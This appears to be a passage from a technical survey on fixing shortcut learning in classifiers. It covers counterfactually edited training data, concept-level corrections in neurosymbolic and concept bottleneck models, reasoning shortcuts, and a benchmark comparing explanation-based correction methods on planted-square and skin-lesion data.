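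For the language inference task, workers edited either the first sentence in a pair (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis) to fit each of the two other labels. Each edit took about four minutes, and three other workers then checked the new label. According to *PairCFR* (2024), a later method for training on such pairs, this produced 9,064 edited pairs from 2,266 originals.

The table shows accuracy on film reviews in percent, for a linear support vector machine (SVM) and for BERT.

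| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the edited ones. Its strongest features included "horror" for negative reviews and "romantic" for positive ones. Editors had no reason to remove the word "horror", so in the combined data it appeared equally often with both labels and stopped predicting either. BERT's accuracy dropped much less on the edited reviews, perhaps because it had been pretrained on so much other text. Training on a mixed set of the same size lowered each model's accuracy on original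 reviews by less than two points.

In natural language inference, BERT trained on 8,300 original sentence pairs scored 77.8% on original test pairs but 44.6% on pairs with an edited premise. When trained on a set of the same size that was mostly edited pairs, it scored 73.5% on the original test pairs and 64.6% on the edited ones. The edits also made the second sentence alone a much weaker clue to the label. A network that saw only that sentence classified 60.2% of original test pairs correctly after training on the original pairs, and 44.0% after training on the mostly edited set.

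Models score high on edited tests partly because they trained on edits written by the same group of workers. The edits also leave traces that let BERT distinguish edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. Testing models on unedited texts is fairer.

### The dispute over new data

Kaushik and colleagues ran such a test with reviews from Amazon and Yelp and with Twitter posts. They trained five kinds of model on either 3,400 original reviews or the mixed set of the same size. The models trained on the mixed set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

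*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), tested whether editors change the words that matter. When the researchers replaced every word that editors had changed in the original training reviews with a random one, an SVM lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced all the other words instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp. The edited words therefore carried evidence that transfers beyond film reviews, while most of the evidence in the other words does not transfer. Replacing words chosen by attention or gradients did not produce this pattern.

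The results for language inference were much less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on ordinary SNLI samples of the same size, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On the out-of-domain MNLI pairs, training with the edits gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Edits repeat most of the original text, so they add less variety. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size.

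RoBERTa did worse on one test when trained with the edits than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves the correct label unchanged but introduces "not", a word that models associate with contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened this association.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for both the gains and the failures. For example, a picture caption describes a lady with two children eating pizza, and an editor makes the true statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false, but because the editor left "two" alone, the word appears once with each label, just as a shortcut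 would. Training on this pair therefore doesn't teach a model to use the word "two".

They show the same thing in a linear model. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let a useful feature $x_2$ have an average value of $\mu_2 y$ in the original texts. If editors flip the label by changing some other feature, $x_2$ keeps its value while $y$ changes sign, so over originals and edits together

$$\mathbb{E}[x_2\,y] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 = 0$$

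The same calculation applies to a shortcut. Editing removes the correlation between the label and every feature the editors leave unchanged, including useful ones. If they change too few of the useful features, the model can perform worse than one trained without edits.

To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits, and the baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows percent accuracy on four types of test edits.

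| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the researchers mixed more types of edit into a training set of fixed size. The pattern was weaker for yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on word replacements beat the baseline on all five types of test edit.

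The size of the training set and the strength of the model also mattered. On MNLI, edits beat ordinary pairs only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Training on edits instead of ordinary pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He also confirmed the suspicion about negation. Sentences with "no" or "not" were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals, and accuracy on the test with the added phrase fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

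The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the clear gains are in sentiment analysis and the failures are mostly in inference. Words of praise and complaint carry over from films to restaurants, and an editor who reverses a whole review usually has to change several of them. In inference, changing a single number, place, action or "not" can be enough to change a sentence pair's label. Even in film reviews, when two people edited the same text, the positions they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. Kaushik and colleagues kept one of the two edits, and keeping both would have covered more of the evidence with little extra effort.

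### Using the difference between the two texts

Ordinary training shuffles originals and edits together and ignores which belongs to which. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use the pairing as an extra signal. If $x_1$ is the negative version of a text and $x_2$ the positive one, moving from $x_1$ to $x_2$ should raise the model's output as directly as possible. The input gradient $g$ at $x_1$ should therefore point in the direction $\hat{g} = x_2 - x_1$. Their explanation loss measures the angle between the two:

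$$L_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot \hat{g}}{\|g\|\,\|\hat{g}\|}$$

It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

In the toy classifier, changing "Spielberg made it dull" to "Spielberg made it moving" gives a difference of −1 for "dull", 1 for "moving" and 0 for the other words. The gradient of the total is −1.5 for "dull", 0.5 for "moving" and 2.0 for "Spielberg", which gives a loss of 0.45. Without the weight on "Spielberg", the loss would be 0.11. Nobody has to mark the name as irrelevant, because the edit leaves it unchanged. In a real network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the lists of numbers that represent the two texts, and training needs second derivatives, as with other gradient penalties.

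The table gives accuracy in percent. The last row pairs texts at random, to check that the right pairing matters.

| Training | Film reviews, edited | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | Inference, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| Originals and edits | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| With gradient supervision | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| With random pairs | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

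For sentiment, gradient supervision raised accuracy on new data by 0.8 to 2.3 points over training on the edits alone, while using random pairs made the model much less accurate. For inference, the edits again hurt accuracy on MNLI, and gradient supervision restored it. But random pairs restored most of it too, so little of that gain came from the content of the edits. Teney and colleagues used simple networks that did poorly at inference in any case, and left large language models to later work. Their loss could also worsen the problem of incomplete edits, since it discourages the model from using anything the editor did not change.

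### Edits written by language models

Early automated edits were less useful for training than human edits. In their follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues used four programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative ones or the reverse. BERT scored 78.4% on Amazon reviews when trained with edits from the best program, compared with 80.0% when trained on original reviews alone and 83.3% when trained with human edits.

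Researchers now mostly get the edits by prompting large language models. *SALAD* (2025) finds the word classes, such as adjectives or verbs, that most affect a classifier's accuracy. It then lists the words of those classes in the prompt and asks the language model to alter them as little as possible. The choice of words therefore depends on what a classifier uses, which may include a shortcut. For natural language inference, *SALAD* only turns entailments into contradictions and contradictions into entailments, leaving out neutral pairs.

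When editing a text, a language model can also fail to change the label, or change far more than it needs to. *iFlip* (2026) has the model revise each edit over several rounds of feedback, and measures the share of edits that flip the label and how small the changes are. These aims conflict, since flipping more labels takes more editing. People and a separate language model also judge the results. *COFFEQA* (2026) describes DISCO, a 2023 system that uses a model trained for the task to filter the edits before a smaller model learns from them.

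Using a classifier to check an edited text's label is risky if the classifier relies on the same shortcut as the model being trained. For example, if a classifier treats Steven Seagal's name as a sign of a negative review, changing "Spielberg made it moving" to "Seagal made it moving" could flip its prediction. The edit would be accepted because it is small and changes the prediction, but the review is still positive, so training on it with a negative label would strengthen the shortcut. To avoid this, Joshi and He propose that a language model rewrite many different parts of each text, which should cover more kinds of evidence, and that people supply the labels.

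*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trains classifiers on edits that a language model wrote in several languages, then tests the classifiers on edits written by people. Training on the machine-written edits generally improved results in every language on a collection of texts sorted by topic.

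## What can be corrected in a neurosymbolic model?

A neurosymbolic model first turns an image into named concepts, such as "cube" and "grey", and a person can correct each concept separately. People correct most models by marking, masking or editing part of the input, which works when the shortcut and the real evidence are in different places, such as different words in a review. If an image classifier should recognise a cube by its shape but relies on its colour, marking the cube as important does not rule out the colour, because shape and colour occupy the same pixels.

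### A shortcut in the same pixels as the evidence

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, use ColorMNIST, a collection of coloured handwritten digits, to demonstrate the problem. In the training images each digit has its own colour, and the test images break this link. A small convolutional network classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, so it had mostly learned the colours.

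Its explanations did not reveal this. One test image shows a zero in the colour that all the nines had in training, and the network classified it as a nine. The Grad-CAM map highlights the zero, so a person checking it would find nothing to correct, because the network already relies on the right pixels. Only someone who knew the training data could guess that colour was at fault.

A model trained with Rieger and colleagues' penalty on single pixels, which carry only colour, classified just 31% of digits correctly when the colours were reversed. Training on recoloured copies of the digits, as in CAIPI, would address the model's reliance on colour more directly, but someone would first have to discover that reliance.

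### From an image to a table

Stammer and colleagues built a model with a concept module, which describes the objects in an image, and a reasoning module, which classifies the image from that description. The model makes and explains a prediction in four steps.

1. Find the objects: a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, and a method called slot attention divides the grid among ten slots. At each location the slots' attention weights add up to 1, so the slots compete for it. After three rounds, each slot should hold one object, and the module predicts that object's size, shape, colour, material and position.
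2. Classify the table: the slots form the rows of a table, which goes to a set transformer, an attention network whose output does not depend on the order of the rows.
3. Score the entries: integrated gradients, with a table of zeros as the baseline, estimate how much each entry contributed to the predicted class. The model keeps only the positive scores.
4. Return to the image: for each row with a high score, the slot's attention map shows where the object is.

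A simple scene might produce this table:

| Object | Size | Shape | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | cube | grey | metal |
| 2 | large | cylinder | red | rubber |
| 3 | small | sphere | blue | rubber |

A heat map could only highlight the first object. The scores for the table can separate that object's properties, for example with 0.8 for "grey" and 0.2 for "cube".

### Correcting regions and concepts

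The explanation loss has one part for each kind of correction:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \lambda \sum_i r(A_i^v, \hat{e}_i^h) + (1-\lambda) \sum_i r(A_i^s, \hat{e}_i^g)$$

In the first part, $A_i^v$ is a person's mask over image $i$ and $\hat{e}_i^h$ is the model's map of the important regions. In the second, $A_i^s$ is a mask over the table and $\hat{e}_i^g$ contains the scores of the table's entries. $\lambda$ divides the weight between the two parts. The function $r$ can be a squared distance from the right evidence or Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty on wrong evidence.

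Suppose the class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. A person marks "large" and "cube" in the first row and "large" and "cylinder" in the second. These four entries get a target of 1 and all the others get 0. If the model gives "grey" a score of 0.8 and each marked entry 0.2, the squared distance is 4 × 0.64 + 0.64, or 3.2. The distance falls to 1.0 if the score for "grey" drops to zero and the marked entries rise to 0.5.

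To test such corrections, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Hans from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

- Class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training and has a random colour in the test images.
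- Class 2 contains a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training but can be rubber in the test images.
- Class 3 contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no shortcut.

CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts, and some of its rules involve positions or counting. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The validation images contain the same shortcuts as the training images.

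| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Image network, regions corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Neurosymbolic model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neurosymbolic model, concepts corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the regions made the image network's heat maps cover the right objects but hardly changed its accuracy, while correcting the concepts raised the neurosymbolic model's accuracy by almost ten points. On CLEVR-Hans7, correcting the regions raised accuracy by nearly five points, slightly more than correcting the concepts did. A mask over the relevant objects at least rules out all the others, which may matter more when the rules are complicated.

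All the models did better on CLEVR-Hans7 even before correction. Stammer and colleagues suggest that with more classes, a large grey cube appears more often in images outside class 1, so grey becomes a weaker clue.

The two uncorrected models are not directly comparable, because the concept module had already learned from CLEVR images in which every object's properties were labelled, while the image network learned the task from class labels. The effect of the corrections is clearer, because each corrected model is compared with its own uncorrected version.

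The corrections also brought the model's explanations closer to the true class rules. On test images, the total difference between the scores and the rules fell by 73% on CLEVR-Hans3 and by 54% on CLEVR-Hans7. It fell by only 29% for the two classes whose rules require counting, such as three spheres in the left half of the image. Stammer and colleagues suspect this is because the set transformer counts poorly.

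In these experiments, a program rather than a person supplied the complete, correct rule for every training image. A real user might notice only that grey looks suspicious. The researchers also assumed that the concept module was nearly perfect and corrected only the reasoning module, so they tested region corrections on the image network alone. When they gave the reasoning module the true table for each scene, the corrected model's test accuracy was nearly perfect. Most of its remaining errors therefore came from misread objects, which corrections to the reasoning module cannot fix.

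### One rule for every image

A correction to a concept can apply to more than one image. A person can say that one object in every class 1 image must be a large cube, or that grey should not matter in any class. The program combines the masks for the single image, its class and the whole collection, so people don't have to repeat the same correction.

Stammer and colleagues tested the rule "never use grey" by penalising the gradient of every "grey" entry. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, a gain well within the variation between runs. Because each class has the same number of test images, these figures imply that average accuracy on the other two classes fell from about 96% to 83%.

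The rule corrected one shortcut but made the model considerably worse elsewhere, which the overall figure does not show. It did not specify any better evidence to use, and it left the metal sphere in class 2 as a shortcut. With the complete rules for every class, the same model reached 91.3%.

In this model the reasoning module is a neural network, so a rule takes effect only through training. A program that reasons with written rules can use a new one immediately. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2026) tested this in *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints*, using a simulated agent that builds toy trucks. The agent starts without knowing the types of truck or their parts, and a teacher interrupts when it makes a mistake.

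Park and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback over 30 series of 40 building tasks. In one version, the teacher only named parts. In another, the teacher also pointed to a better part, and the agent stored the case in full detail, for example that a dump truck should not get a blue cabin of one type when a red cabin of another type is available. In the last version, the teacher stated the general rule behind the correction, such as "dump trucks have a dumper", and the agent added it to its planning program.

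Storing individual cases did not reliably improve on naming parts, probably because such a specific case rarely comes up again. General rules consistently reduced errors. The agent recognised parts about equally well in all three versions, so the rules improved its planning, not its vision. Park and colleagues used a controlled dialogue and gave the agent the exact outline and position of every object, so the result may not carry over to free conversation or real cameras.

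### Right labels from wrong concepts

A correction such as "never use grey" is useful only if the model's concept "grey" represents the colour grey. Stammer and colleagues could rely on this because their concept module had learned from labelled objects. Developers usually train neurosymbolic models on the final labels alone because labelling every concept is expensive, so these models can learn concepts that do not match their names.

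*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network reads two handwritten digits and a fixed rule adds them. The training data consist of two pairs of images, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. Suppose the network reads every 2 as 4, every 3 as 1, every 4 as 3 and every 5 as 6. The first sum is then 3 + 6 = 9 and the second is 1 + 4 = 5, so the model predicts both sums correctly even though the network misreads all four digits.

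This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a neurosymbolic model reaches correct labels through wrongly learned concepts. More data can remove it. If the training set also contains two 5s with the label 10, the network must read 5 correctly, and the first pair then determines how it must read 4. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the label 8 determines how it must read 3, and the remaining pair then determines how it must read 2.

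For some rules, no amount of labelled data is enough. Take a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian makes the right decision in all four possible situations. Training cannot correct it, because the probability of stopping is a sum:

$$p(\text{stop}) = p(\text{pedestrian only}) + p(\text{red light only}) + p(\text{both})$$

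Moving probability from one of these terms to another changes neither the total nor the loss.

The number of shortcuts grows quickly. If a label follows from $M$ combinations of concepts, a sufficiently flexible network can replace each of them with any of the $M$, which gives $M^M$ possible mappings. Three combinations lead to stopping and one to driving on, so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings get every decision right, but only one of them also gets every concept right.

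The confusion becomes dangerous when developers reuse the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when someone is in the road. Its explanations will also be false, since they refer to a red light when there is only a pedestrian.

### Why better reasoning does not repair them

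In the driving example, the reasoning rule is already correct, and the model uses both concepts as people would want. Asking it to rely more on "pedestrian" would strengthen a concept that responds to red lights. The reasoning module receives only the names and values of the concepts, so nothing in its input shows that the two names have been swapped.

Adding rules can help if they limit what the concepts may mean. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights never appear together. When an image shows a pedestrian and a green light, this rule stops the network from reporting the pedestrian as a red light. But developers have to think of such a rule, and some tasks have none. For example, adding a condition to the sum of two digits would change what a sum is.

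A second task over the same concepts can also narrow the possible readings. Marconato and colleagues propose predicting the product of the two digits as well as the sum. This rules out the misreading above, because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets both answers right, although they state that only the correct reading remains. To rule out this swap with these two training pairs, developers would also need a task that depends on order, such as deciding whether the first digit is larger.

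### Labels and examples for concepts

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts and penalise the network for getting them wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misidentify concepts in the rest. Developers can reduce this work by making the network process each object separately, so that a label for a 4 in one pair of digits also applies to a 4 in any other pair. Large pretrained models could supply the labels with less human effort, but they sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

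Another way to save labels is to collect them only for uncertain concepts. An ordinary neurosymbolic model is often very confident about concepts it has learned wrongly. A 2024 method called bears therefore trains several concept networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different solutions. One may mistake pedestrians for red lights while another does the reverse, but all of them must recognise green lights to predict the labels. Where the networks disagree, their averaged prediction becomes uncertain, and a person labels those concepts first. Marconato and colleagues report that this takes fewer concept labels than choosing concepts by a single model's uncertainty.

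Prototypes can reduce the labelling to a single example per concept. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, present such a method, called Soft-PNet. They take one labelled image of each digit, make slightly altered copies, and average the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent them. This average is the prototype $\bar{z}_c$ of digit $c$. The probability that a new image $x$ shows digit $c$ depends on its distance from each prototype:

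$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-\bar{z}_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\lVert f(x)-\bar{z}_{c'}\rVert^2)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's representation of the image. With only two digits to choose from, an image at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9 is a 4 with a probability of 0.88.

The program then combines this evidence with the label. If two digits add up to 10, it considers only pairs with that sum, such as 1 and 9 or 2 and 8. It favours the correct pair by giving more weight to those that resemble the prototypes, then trains the network towards the weighted mixture.

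Galván-López and colleagues compared Soft-PNet with a 2023 method that uses no labelled concepts and with a 2025 prototype method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia. In the first task, each training pair had two even numbers or two odd numbers, and each test pair had one of each. In the second, the models classified 4 × 4 Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs.

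| Task and measure | No labelled concepts (2023) | Prototypes (2025) | Soft-PNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums: digits | 27.3 | 85.4 | 96.4 |
| Sums: final label | 5.1 | 73.8 | 93.0 |
| Sudoku: digits | 31.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Sudoku: final label | 75.8 | 91.2 | 89.8 |

In the first column, the model judged three quarters of the Sudoku boards correctly while misreading two thirds of the digits, which shows that the final label can be very misleading. Both prototype methods read nearly all the digits correctly. On the sums, the 2025 method's results varied greatly between runs because some runs still ended in a reasoning shortcut.

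However, the labelled examples account for only part of the improvement. When Galván-López and colleagues removed the prototype component from Soft-PNet, it still read 90.0% of the Sudoku digits correctly, but its accuracy on whole boards fell to 59.9%. Keeping the prototypes but considering only one possible solution per board lowered both scores more, to 73.0% and 50.6%.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many reasoning shortcuts as labelling every concept, provided that the network's representations of different concepts form separate clusters. Handwritten digits usually form such clusters, but concepts in street scenes are harder to separate. In the comparison by Marconato and colleagues, neither concept labels nor prototypes removed every shortcut on real dashcam images.

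### Correcting one prediction or the whole model

Concept labels are a standard part of training in a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a set of named concepts and then computes the class from those concepts alone. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, give the example of a bird with a white body, a flat yellow bill and orange legs, which the model classifies as a duck. The training loss combines errors on the class with errors on the concepts:

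$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha L_{\text{concept}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the concept errors.

A person can correct such a model while using it. If it misses the yellow bill, the person changes that concept's value from 0.1 to 1 and the model recomputes the class. This corrects the current prediction but leaves every parameter unchanged, so the model will probably miss the bill again in a similar picture. To make the correction last, developers add the picture and its corrected concepts to the training data, so that the concept loss penalises the error during further training. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses and suggests further training as a way to stop the model from repeating a mistake, but offers no experiments on how many corrections this would take.

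The effect of even a one-time fix depends on how the model combines its concepts. Most concept bottleneck models use a weighted sum, which cannot express some simple rules. An arctic fox has white fur or brown fur depending on the season. Suppose a model gives both concepts a weight of 1, and for a white fox it predicts 0.9 for white fur and 0.8 for brown. The score for "arctic fox" is 1.7. If a person correctly sets brown fur to 0, the score falls to 0.9, so the correction makes the right class less likely.

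Vemuri and colleagues add a layer that learns logical relations between pairs of concepts. The layer can represent "one or the other but not both" as $a + b - 2ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of the two concepts. For the fox, this expression equals 0.26 before the correction and 0.90 after it. The layer also improved ordinary accuracy, from 75.2% to 81.1% on a set of bird photographs and from 55.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

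Correcting a model's concepts at test time can fail to correct its answer if the model learned both its concepts and its reasoning from class labels alone. In the driving example, the rule is fixed and correct, so setting "pedestrian" and "red light" to their true values produces the right decision even if the network had swapped them. A model that learns its own rule may have fitted it to the wrong concepts, and it can then give a wrong answer even when every concept has its true value. Marconato and colleagues call these failures joint reasoning shortcuts and note that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Labelling the concepts makes them more accurate but does not guarantee that the model learns the right rule.

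Some image classifiers let people correct part-prototypes instead of named concepts. Part-prototypes are typical image parts that the network finds during training, and it classifies a new image by looking for similar parts. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a method by Bontempelli and colleagues in which people say which part-prototypes the model may use, and the model learns from their answers. If a bird classifier has learned to treat a patch of water as a sign of ducks, one correction can discourage it from using water in any image.

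People cannot always interpret these parts, so the method also lets them supply their own concepts. This matters for shortcuts like those in CLEVR-Hans, because a part-prototype showing a grey cube contains both the colour and the shape. Forbidding the prototype would remove the shape, which is useful evidence, along with the colour shortcut, but the model could still rely on grey if the prototype were allowed.

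## Which methods remove a known shortcut?

When a shortcut covers its own part of an image, rather than being hidden in concepts, researchers can give every method an equally good correction and so compare the methods fairly. Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods this way.

### A planted square

Friedrich and colleagues used two standard collections of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, each with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. As in Teso and Kersting's clothing test, they put a grey square in a corner of each image, and its shade identified the class in training but was random in testing. The squares were four pixels wide.

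A planted shortcut gives the clearest test because researchers know exactly which pixels are misleading, and a program can draw a perfect mask for every image. They can also train the same network on images without the shortcut to see how much accuracy a correction could recover. Real datasets rarely come with perfect masks or a shortcut-free version.

Shortcuts in text are very different from the square, which has no meaning, never overlaps the digit or garment, and appears in every training image. The word "not", for example, is a shortcut in some sentence pairs and the deciding evidence in others. Schramowski and colleagues remark that right and wrong reasons are harder to define for language than for images. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trade-off between shortcuts that people can easily see and shortcuts that are complex,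 and finds that most of the available test collections are for image classification. Success with the squares is therefore only weak evidence that a method would work on text.

### Six methods on the same images

Four of the six methods penalise a model for relying on the wrong evidence: Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, its Grad-CAM version, the influence-function penalty and CDEP. HINT rewards a model for relying on the right evidence, so its masks marked the digit or garment instead of the square. The sixth method uses counterexamples, for which a program added one copy of each image with the marked pixels randomised.

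The benchmark also includes about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions. Some harmless lesions have coloured patches beside them, which were already in the photographs and not added as a test. Friedrich and colleagues removed the photographs with patches from the main test set, so that a network could not score well by relying on them. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

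| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

Every method recovered most of the lost accuracy on digits, but the results differed more on clothing. The square lowered the uncorrected network's accuracy on clothing by 31 points, and the gradient penalty recovered all of them. Counterexamples and the influence-function penalty came within two points of a network trained without the square. The Grad-CAM penalty recovered about two thirds of the loss, perhaps because its coarse map blurs such a small square. HINT recovered none of it, and Friedrich and colleagues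 suspect that rewarding attention to the garment was not enough to stop the network from also using the square.

### Patches beside skin lesions

No method raised accuracy on the skin lesions, and the influence-function penalty lowered it by eight points. To see whether the networks had at least stopped looking at the patches, Friedrich and colleagues devised a wrong-reason score:

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

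Here $m_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ belongs to the shortcut and 0 otherwise. To find $b_i$, a program sets negative attributions to zero, scales each map to run from 0 to 1, and sets $b_i$ to 1 if the pixel's scaled attribution exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all test maps. If 4 of the 16 pixels in a planted square exceed the threshold, the score is 25%. The table gives the average score in percent for attributions from input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME.

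| Training | Clothing: gradients | Clothing: Grad-CAM | Clothing: LIME | Skin: gradients | Skin: Grad-CAM | Skin: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Influence-function penalty | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
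| CDEP | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

On skin lesions, most of the scores fell while accuracy stayed the same, which Friedrich and colleagues take as a sign that the corrections improved the explanations. A method can also lower a score simply by training on the same kind of attribution the score measures. On clothing, the gradient penalty brought the gradient score to zero, but the LIME score was still 27.4%. Training on counterexamples doesn't use attributions, and it changed each skin lesion score by about two points or less. The strongest evidence of a real effect on skin lesions is for the Grad-CAM penalty, which lowered all three scores by a wide margin.

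The clothing results also show that the score is a poor guide to accuracy. The Grad-CAM penalty scored far better than the gradient penalty when measured with Grad-CAM (4.6% against 24.2%), but the network trained with it was 11 points less accurate. The score counts highlighted pixels after rescaling each map, so it does not measure how much the prediction would change without those pixels.

A second skin lesion test set can be used to check more directly whether the networks use the patches. It contains the same malignant lesions, but its harmless ones have patches. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on this set and 88.4% on the set without patches, a gap of 4.6 points. A network that ignored the patches should have little gap, unless the harmless lesions with patches are easier for some other reason. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the gap only to 3.9 points, and four of the other methods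 increased it. The networks therefore probably still used the patches, regardless of what their maps showed.

### Wrong and incomplete corrections

The masks so far were perfect, but masks drawn by a person would not be. Friedrich and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with masks that covered only half of the correct area, and with arbitrary masks that covered a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge, away from both the square and the object. Arbitrary masks contain no useful information, so they should not affect accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with no correction.

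| Method | Digits: arbitrary | Digits: half | Digits: full | Clothing: arbitrary | Clothing: half | Clothing: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
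| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

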